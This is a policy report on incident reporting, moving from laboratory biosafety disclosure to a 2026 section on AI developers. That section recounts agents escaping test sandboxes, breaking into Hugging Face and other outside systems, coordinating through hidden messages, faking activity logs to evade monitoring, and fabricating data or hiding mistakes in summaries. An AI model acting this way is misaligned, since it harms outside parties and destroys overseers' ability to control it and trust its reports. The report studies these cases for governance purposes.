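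Destroying the names in reports protects the people who file them, but it also limits what analysts can learn. If four reports of torn gloves arrive in a year, analysts may be unable to tell whether they came from one careless laboratory or from four that bought the same faulty gloves. They also cannot check a year later whether anyone fixed the problem. CDC could not work this way with select agent reports, because it has to know which laboratory to inspect. Destroying names therefore suits a recipient like NASA, which only has to learn from the reports, while a regulator has to rely on the weaker legal promise of confidentiality.

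### When the details identify the laboratory

Removing names achieves little if only a few laboratories fit the description that remains. Suppose Galveston had reported its 2024 Chapare virus incident to a confidential system instead of publishing it. The system might have circulated a summary in which a worker in a level 4 laboratory pricked a finger in August after handling an infected guinea pig. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the country has ten such laboratories, three of them work with Chapare virus and one has published experiments on guinea pigs. Anyone who knew the field could quickly identify the laboratory, and its staff could probably identify the worker.

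Biosafety specialists at a university that put its incident reports online told GAO that researchers in the agricultural laboratories had feared retaliation from groups opposed to their work, so the managers removed anything that would let outsiders identify a person or a laboratory. But other scientists could still work out who was involved fairly easily if a report mentioned the pathogen and what the worker was doing with it.

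Analysts can obscure such details by writing "a hemorrhagic fever virus," leaving out the month, or waiting until they can describe several similar cases together. This makes the account less useful, and sometimes useless. A warning about the meningitis infections would not have helped the microbiologists in Alabama and Michigan if it had left out the name of the bacterium.

The conflict is less serious than that example suggests, because so many ordinary laboratories handle *N. meningitidis* that naming it identifies none of them. With Chapare virus, the few laboratories that need to know the pathogen could receive a private message, and the rest could receive a general warning about uncapping needles. Specialists at those few laboratories would still guess where the accident had happened. Unless they review the worker's grant applications, though, they are less of a threat to the worker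 than a newspaper or a hostile legislator.

### Checking the secret reports

Confidentiality rules that protect honest workers can also help a dishonest institution hide what it did. A university that discovered its staff had been handling a pathogen without approval could file the matter as a near miss in a protected system, then tell inspectors, journalists and injured workers that the file is confidential. Even without such a system, Texas A&M kept an infection from CDC for a year, and a broad privilege would have given its lawyers another reason to refuse Hammond's requests.

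The best safeguard is to protect the report but not the facts in it. Medical records, pathogen inventories and training records would stay open to anyone already entitled to see them, even if a protected report covered the same event. The Texas A&M e-mails would also have remained available, because officials wrote them in the ordinary course of their work. As in the Kentucky ruling, an institution could not use the protected system to avoid filing a report it already owed to a regulator.

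Somebody then has to look at those records. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* points out that laboratories often have to record accidents in a ledger or computer system, but the information goes no further. An inspector can compare the ledger with the reports that reached the regulator. GAO says select agent inspectors already interview staff and read medical surveillance documents, incident records and biosafety committee minutes. In 2010 CDC was only beginning to have enough data to notice which laboratories were not reporting. INPO treats a year-to-year fall in a plant's reports as a possible problem, not as evidence of safety.

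Inspecting the ledger may also discourage people from writing in it. A worker who trusts the biosafety officer may not trust a federal inspector who can recommend a fine. Congress could borrow the FAA's rule. Inspectors would use the ledger to find incidents the institution should have reported, but could not use an entry as evidence against the person who made it.

Reporting systems also make exceptions for crimes and deliberate misconduct. The veterans' hospitals, for example, gave no immunity for intentionally unsafe acts and kept their ordinary disciplinary systems. These exceptions are necessary, but they probably catch few people, because hardly anyone will confess to a crime on a safety form. A colleague is more likely to report the crime, and one who wants it investigated needs a way to reach an investigator.

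The NRC has such a channel, the Allegations Program, for concerns about nuclear safety. It does not routinely offer confidentiality. If someone asks for it, the NRC sends a letter that lists when it would not keep the person's identity secret, for example if Congress or a law enforcement agency requested it. This is a much weaker promise than NASA's, but at least the worker knows its limits beforehand.

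Published totals let outsiders see how many reports a confidential reporting system receives. Under the select agent law, the health department must give two congressional committees a yearly summary of thefts, losses and releases, including what it did about them and any gaps in safety practices. The number of registered laboratories that had reported nothing for five years would be more revealing, and publishing it would not identify any of them.

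A December 2022 amendment added a stronger check on federal laboratories. Within 72 hours of receiving a report of a release, loss or theft at one of them, the department must tell the committees and name the laboratory. It must send an update within another 14 days. Outside scrutiny is especially valuable here because CDC both regulates select agents and runs laboratories that use them. These rules do not cover university laboratories. But if any registered laboratory has a release outside its containment area and the department finds a threat to public health, it must alert state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. Neighbors have the strongest claim to know in that case, although they must rely on the department's judgment of the threat.

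### Biosafety committees publish their minutes

NIH has recently moved toward more public disclosure. Biosafety committees have long had to give their minutes to anyone who asked. Hammond found most of the incidents he describes in such minutes, and the watchdog group U.S. Right to Know has used freedom of information requests to build a public collection, *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told institutions to post the minutes of all meetings held on or after June 1, 2025, on a public website as soon as the committee approves them. NIH also began publishing each committee's members by name and role.

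NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* says the minutes must give each project's title, principal investigator and biosafety level, and confirm that the staff have suitable training. The minutes must also record the main points of discussion and the reasons for decisions, but need not attribute remarks to individual members. They must stay online for at least five years.

Committees may black out trade secrets, members' home addresses and telephone numbers, and specific information that would directly compromise institutional or national security. They generally may not black out information widely available elsewhere, such as the names of members and investigators or the agents a laboratory uses. Some committees have withheld more. Virginia Tech's *Policy on Minutes Accessibility* (2011), which its committee reapproved in 2022, also exempts "specific details regarding animal experimentation,"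 which is not among NIH's examples.

The posting rule has a large gap because it covers only research under the NIH Guidelines for genetically modified material. When the rule took effect, the committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) noted that it did not have to post anything about other projects. An accident with an unmodified virus might therefore never appear online.

That may soon change, because on August 19, 2026, the agency published a draft policy on "biohazards" to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invites responses until October 19, and according to NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), the agency planned to publish the final version in the fall. Under a draft template for incident reports (NIH, 2026), institutions would have to report events such as needlesticks, animal bites, failed protective equipment and failed decontamination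 if those events posed a significant risk to human health.

The draft would also make the minutes more informative about accidents, because a compulsory template requires committees to record safety incidents and rule breaches, or to write "nothing to report" if there were none (NIH, 2026). A false statement that nothing happened is harder to excuse than a missing entry, which an institution can explain as an oversight.

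Under the select agent law, CDC may not release a university's report of an accident with a select agent in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The draft policy would require the university's committee to record an incident that it reviewed, and the committee could not black out the agent's name if the laboratory's work with it was already widely known. The two rules do not strictly conflict, because the law binds federal agencies and the draft binds research institutions. But a researcher who was counting on CDC to keep an accident secret might find it on the university's website.

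Posted minutes also make it harder to keep reports anonymous in a separate confidential system. They link an investigator's name to a pathogen, a type of experiment and a biosafety level. Anyone with a de-identified account of an accident could search the minutes for a match, and a match would be easiest to find for pathogens that few laboratories handle.

### Whether committees have become less candid

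No study seems to have compared minutes from before and after June 2025, but minutes from January 2026 show how one committee reacted. The biosafety committee of Main Line Health (2026), a hospital group near Philadelphia, worried that someone might misuse the information to harm its staff. Members agreed to replace full names with initials and to amend minutes that were already online, though the minutes of that meeting still give everyone's full name. Using initials appears to break NIH's rule on names, and it gives members little protection because NIH itself publishes the names of all active committees' members.

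The committee was franker about safety. It recorded that a needle in a waste bag had injured a support worker, and that the laboratory's staff had received new training. It also wrote that two research plans were too vague for a proper risk assessment, and named the investigator. These minutes come from a single committee, and they cannot show what members decided not to say.

Other committees might become more guarded in ways that are harder to see. NIH does not let them conduct official business by e-mail, but members may use e-mail to review projects before a meeting. A member with an awkward question about a colleague's experiment could ask it in those e-mails, and the public would read only that the committee had approved the project unanimously.

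Researchers could test for this fairly easily, because older minutes remain available on request. They could count how many incidents each committee's minutes recorded, and how often its members asked for changes to an experiment, before and after June 2025. If both fell while the number of incident reports their institutions sent to NIH stayed the same, the committees probably became less candid. The effect might be small, since members knew before 2025 that an outsider could ask for the minutes.

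## How incidents at AI developers came to light in 2026

AI developers also have to decide whom to tell when something goes wrong, and several faced that decision repeatedly in 2026. Agents are AI programs that pursue a goal on a computer with little supervision. Developers train and test them in closed environments meant to keep them away from the outside world. In the incidents discussed here, an agent acts outside its permitted scope and reaches a real system, such as another company's servers or a government website.

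The table lists the main cases that became public. The delay runs from the event to the first public disclosure by anyone.

| Event | Date | First disclosure | Delay | Did a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April | Anthropic, July 30 | Up to 4 months | No |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Reuters, September | About 4 months | No |
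| Anthropic model files visa applications with the State Department | May and August | Anthropic, October | 2 to 5 months | Apparently not |
| Incident involving Australia's Medicare portal | June | September | About 3 months | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, July 16 | 3 days | Not in California |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, October | About 3 months | Apparently not |
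| Meta agents enter outside systems | By August | Meta, August | Unclear | No |
| Google incident | By September | Press report, which Google confirmed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agents in a Trajectory Labs test probe Epoch AI's website | October | Both organizations, November 13 | About a month | No |

### Who noticed first

The quickest disclosure came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, which announced on July 16 that an automated attacker had broken in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they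 reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack took place on July 11–13, and OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public, and OpenAI then voluntarily announced that its own models had carried it out. Hugging Face had apparently not traced the attack to OpenAI, so OpenAI might have been able to keep quiet, though it would have risked someone else making the connection.

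OpenAI also let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But the investigators could look only at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. After the collision over Washington, the National Transportation Safety Board had enough access to blame the FAA for ignoring its own data, but nobody outside OpenAI had enough access to decide whether the company had made a similar mistake.

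The German case took much longer to emerge. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a website in Germany in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Late disclosure seems to have been common. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

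A company may disclose an incident late because it detected it late, not because it hid it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. In the first, a model was told to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In the second, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notification.

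AI developers have one advantage over laboratories in finding incidents. A pricked finger leaves no record unless the worker makes one, but developers can log what their agents do and find incidents later if they search the logs.

### Did one disclosure lead to others?

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On July 30, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their own records. Matias and Zhang (2026) support this in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, writing that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed before.

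That wording leaves open whether the companies found these incidents in July or already knew about some of them and were waiting for another company to disclose first, since admitting that its models broke into someone's servers is less embarrassing for the second company than for the first. Either way, OpenAI's disclosure helped to bring out incidents that might otherwise have stayed private. The disclosures might have come together anyway if models at several companies became capable of breaking out at about the same time, but that would explain the timing of the incidents better than the timing of the announcements. Anthropic's incidents began in April, and it announced them less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

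KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had avoided such incidents. By the end of September, Meta and Google had each acknowledged one. Something similar happened in 2000, when the CDC asked about meningitis and learned of unreported laboratory infections. The AI cases are some of the better evidence for Hammond's claim that exposure increases reporting, at least in the short run and where old records survive. They don't show whether companies will keep such detailed records in future.

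On November 13, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes AI benchmarks, each published a report on the same incident. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for answers that did not exist, and went back to it twice after Trajectory had redirected them to a copy. They did no harm. Trajectory admitted to a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before testing, monitor tests actively and report fully afterward.

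Neely, a business adviser, thinks both were careful and candid because each knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but he concedes that both also had reputational reasons to be open, and that two reports are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

His explanation fits several of the other cases. When an agent reaches someone else's system, it can leave a second set of records that the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face, the State Department and the Philadelphia police all had such records, even if they did not know what the records meant. A developer that stays silent therefore risks someone else working out what happened. That risk is absent when an agent gets around its controls without leaving the company's own systems, so the public is least likely to hear of those cases. They are the closest equivalent at AI developers to a laboratory worker pricking a finger while alone.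 KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to disclose it, and found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say.

### What the law required

KQED pointed out in July that no law in force required developers to tell the public about incidents like these, although California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches. Developers' existing duties are to report to governments, and these apply only above a high threshold.

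California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, four kinds of event count:

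- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

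A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only one of the four kinds of event that can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

The law keeps developers' reports largely out of public view. It exempts them from the state's public records act, according to the text that CounselStack reproduces, though the office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that even this report might reveal which company had an incident, much as a summary of an accident in a level 4 laboratory could identify the laboratory. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic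 risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

SB 53 is closer to the rules on select agents than to aviation's ASRS. Reports are compulsory and confidential, but the reporting provisions offer no immunity. According to the National Law Review, the attorney general enforces the law, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Workers get more protection than companies, because the law prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

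New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the incidents in the table. Matias and Zhang argue that the act gives some developers a reason to avoid reporting.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system has led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition is based mainly on harm that has occurred and excludes near misses. Under Article 73, companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report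 a death and 15 days to report the rest.

Those deadlines apply to systems that the act classes as high-risk. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI. But GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Other companies therefore had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

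In October, the US National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance with a much lower threshold for what counts as an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, so the term covers many events that safety specialists in other fields would call near misses. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies do not treat an outsider tricking the agent into misbehaving as the primary cause of a control incident.

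| Rule | Binding? | What triggers it | Covers near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Only some deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Death or other serious harm | No |
| US agencies' guidance | No | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls | Yes |

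Companies are therefore free to ignore the rules that cover most near misses. Under GAO's standard, which counts potential as well as actual harm, some incidents in the first table might call for compulsory reporting even though nobody was hurt.

### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

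The definition explains most of this. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, so the categories that require physical harm do not apply. There is also no sign that the damage approached $1 billion.

Deception is more arguable. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around OpenAI's monitoring. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion seems narrower. It covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The officials may instead have thought that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, but they have not said so publicly.

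If a well-documented case leaves this much room for argument, a company that wants to avoid reporting can probably find a reason. The company is also the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, as the University of Wisconsin was with the detached air hose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

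Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after OpenAI's leaders opposed it. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### The inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack even though the company had not been required to report it. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, Axios reported.

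An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not appear to have been a penalty for that disclosure.

Companies nonetheless had reason to think candor was risky. Hoefer observes that a frank report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they help anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

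Some companies still disclosed incidents after California and the Senate began investigating OpenAI. Anthropic came forward in October, and Trajectory published its failures in November. In both cases, however, someone outside the company already had some evidence of what had happened. If fear of investigation keeps any companies silent, they will probably be those whose incidents left no such evidence, and a count of public disclosures would not reveal their silence.

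### What the White House demanded

President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, around the end of September. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The first company to receive this warning, Anthropic, had itself told the government about the visa applications.

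The task force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks but discussed no new laws or rules, so the demand for immediate disclosure had no new legal duty behind it.

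Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research and engineering, took on designing a process for developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks and other incidents. Companies have reason to ask who else will read those alerts, because the FAA's own reporting program failed in 1975. The task force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which was already investigating the companies expected to report.

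The October guidance also creates channels for developers to voluntarily share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Of the three, NIST is the most like NASA because it is not a regulator. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the AI center that prepared the guidance for NIST were informally reporting to a White House office. Some people saw this as a threat to the center's independence. A company that trusted NIST to keep its reports from officials who might punish it would have to reconsider that trust.

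In November the task force also began to discuss protection from penalties, but accounts differ on who would get it. Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Bloomberg described this as a shift from threats to incentives. CNA, citing the administration's statement on the same meeting, describes options for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed.

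If the relief covers only victims, it might help a company in Hugging Face's position after an incident like the one in July, but it would give a developer in OpenAI's position no new reason to report it.

Michael told the November meeting that he was making progress on national standards for reporting incidents. On December 3 the task force met with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. CNA's list of milestones gives no date for the reporting process.

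## Designs for AI incident reporting

While the White House task force was working on its reporting process, an industry alliance, OpenAI and several researchers published designs of their own. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use a literature review to develop a checklist that is useful for comparing these designs. The checklist covers what a system is for, who sends and receives reports, which events count, whether near misses are included, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

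### An exchange run by industry

On August 4, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 member organizations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Contributors to the draft came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

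Joining would be voluntary, but members would take on duties. They would have to report three kinds of incident, along with certain near misses:

- An AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorization.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a developer whose agent mistook a real server for a simulated one would still have to report the event.

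A member would tell the affected organization as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate," and an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would keep the prompts, the record of what the agent did, and the permissions and credentials it had. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls, possibly with ready-made tests and detection rules.

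The Linux Foundation cites aviation's ASRS as a precedent. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software through which an agent acts would be the equivalent of a flight recorder. These comparisons mix up two parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders help investigators explain crashes, which ASRS does not handle. ASRS analysts work from the pilot's account. SAFE would promise confidentiality, as ASRS does, but collect the kind of evidence crash investigators use. Such evidence explains an incident better than a company's summary, but it is also more useful to anyone who sues the company.

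SAFE offers no legal protection against that. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights," and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member keeps for SAFE. Even without SAFE, a court could demand a company's logs, but only if the company had kept them. The alliance is betting that companies will take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback."

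SAFE also lacks an independent body to receive reports, as NASA does for ASRS. The participating organizations would run it, with governments only as observers. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported to ASRS that he had strayed into controlled airspace after missing part of a radio instruction. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he explains that he trusted ASRS because NASA was public, had no commercial interest and could not punish him. He would keep AI incident reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, and he would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe. The early history of ASRS supports his concern about who receives the reports, since pilots ignored a generous waiver until NASA took over.

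OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were responsible for most of the known break-ins of 2026, do not belong to the alliance. They have a private agreement with Google, Meta and other companies to share information about flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how, or how much, the companies use this agreement. The agreement's membership resembles that of INPO, the nuclear industry's confidential exchange, but INPO also sends inspectors to check whether a plant is withholding reports.

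### OpenAI's rules for publishing its own failures

OpenAI created its framework because outsiders exposed an incident. On September 4, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The wiki appears to be the website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for doing so. The company wrote that it was "past time" to define them, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment*.

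The rules appeared on September 16 in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment is behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, they put each case on one of three tracks:

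- **Ready for disclosure:** The case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** The case needs more technical review, and the target is 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** The case is complex and may involve notifying outsiders. It has no fixed deadline.

OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slowest track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The deadlines therefore cover the simpler cases and may not apply when an agent has broken into someone else's system.

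ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarizes the six reports that OpenAI published along with the rules. When one unreleased model summarized its work so that it could continue, it inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered similar summaries to hide mistakes from the user. A model looking for earnings figures used a password-like key it had found exposed online, still could not get the figures, and made them up. Another had calculated the answer to a question about lakes but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. In the fifth case, agents used a software repository as a message board, and in the sixth, agents used a public website to exchange files they were supposed to keep local.

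OpenAI would have to publish incidents much faster than it has so far. It discovered the lake and key cases on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published them 114 days later. Even the newest case, found on August 9, took 38 days to publish. The lake case may have gone unnoticed for months before May 25, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a very similar event in October 2025.

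Still, at least the two cases of altered summaries seem to have left no evidence outside OpenAI. Outsiders could hardly have exposed them, so publishing them is a better sign of candor than disclosures by companies whose victims had their own records. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and nobody outside the company knows what it left out. OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often models misbehave. It also said that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

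The table sets the two designs beside ASRS.

| | ASRS | SAFE, as proposed | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Member organizations | Employees to OpenAI, then OpenAI to the public |
| What | Errors and hazards, but not accidents or crimes | Unauthorized access, breaches and some near misses | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose |
| To whom | NASA | The exchange and the affected organization | The public |
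| How fast | Within 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Four business days | Six or 12 business days, with no limit for complex cases |
| Protection | Removal of names and limited immunity | Confidentiality only | None |
| What the public sees | Accounts without names | A preliminary report, when appropriate | The company's own account |

### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Neither SAFE nor OpenAI's framework can force a company to report incidents. In a brief published two days after OpenAI's rules, GovAI asks lawmakers to require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them and shared the lessons with the industry. ASRS has no such check. To encourage early and frank reports,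 GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors, legal protections for companies that report.

GovAI also wants agents to be easier to trace to the company that runs them. Hugging Face detected its intruders but apparently could not tell whose they were. Better tracing would help victims expose a developer that stayed silent, so it would strengthen public exposure as well as official reporting.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system for the most extreme threats. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not endanger national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without security training break into a realistic network. If a user came close to doing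 so with the model's help, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack failed. The agency could study the model and its documentation and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega took the parts of this system from American rules for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens. His definition covers near misses without listing them in advance, which should make it harder to evade than California's four categories. But a developer that writes cautious, narrow claims would have fewer incidents to report, so someone would have to review the claims too. The proposal covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that developers could also write such arguments for internal use. In its basic form, his system would have missed many of the break-ins of 2026 because they happened in testing.

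In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends "adverse event reporting," a term from medicine, to monitor the harm models do after release, and suggests that existing regulators could often act on the reports. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a safe harbor. Unlike GovAI's proposal, which protects developers that admit their faults, these measures protect the people who look for them.

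Bommasani and colleagues add that reporting thresholds should depend on a policy's goal. By that test, SB 53's threshold is much better suited to a state that wants to hear only about catastrophes than to one that wants to prevent them, since California's officials had no right to a report on the attack on Hugging Face.

### When the reporter is a company

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers immunity to individuals, which helps pilots who worry about their licenses. An AI developer that reports its agent's behavior worries instead about regulators, lawsuits, customers and investors, and immunity for individuals addresses none of these concerns.

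Inside the company, reporting still depends on individuals. Anthropic's three break-ins came from tests that someone had misconfigured. An engineer who discovers such a mistake, perhaps their own, has to decide whether to flag it. The employer can punish that engineer much more easily than any regulator can, so the veterans' hospitals are a better guide than ASRS. Staff there gave their names when reporting to their own hospital once they had seen that reports led to new procedures instead of reprimands. OpenAI's rule that any employee may flag a case could work in the same way if the company treats the people who made the mistakes well.

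A developer's decision to send a report outside the company is more like the one that laboratories face. The worker at Texas A&M told the university, which told nobody else. Developers and universities have similar reasons for silence, though a university worries about its grants and a developer about its sales and share price. A developer preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was, has particular reason to worry about investors, because no immunity law can stop investors from selling their shares.

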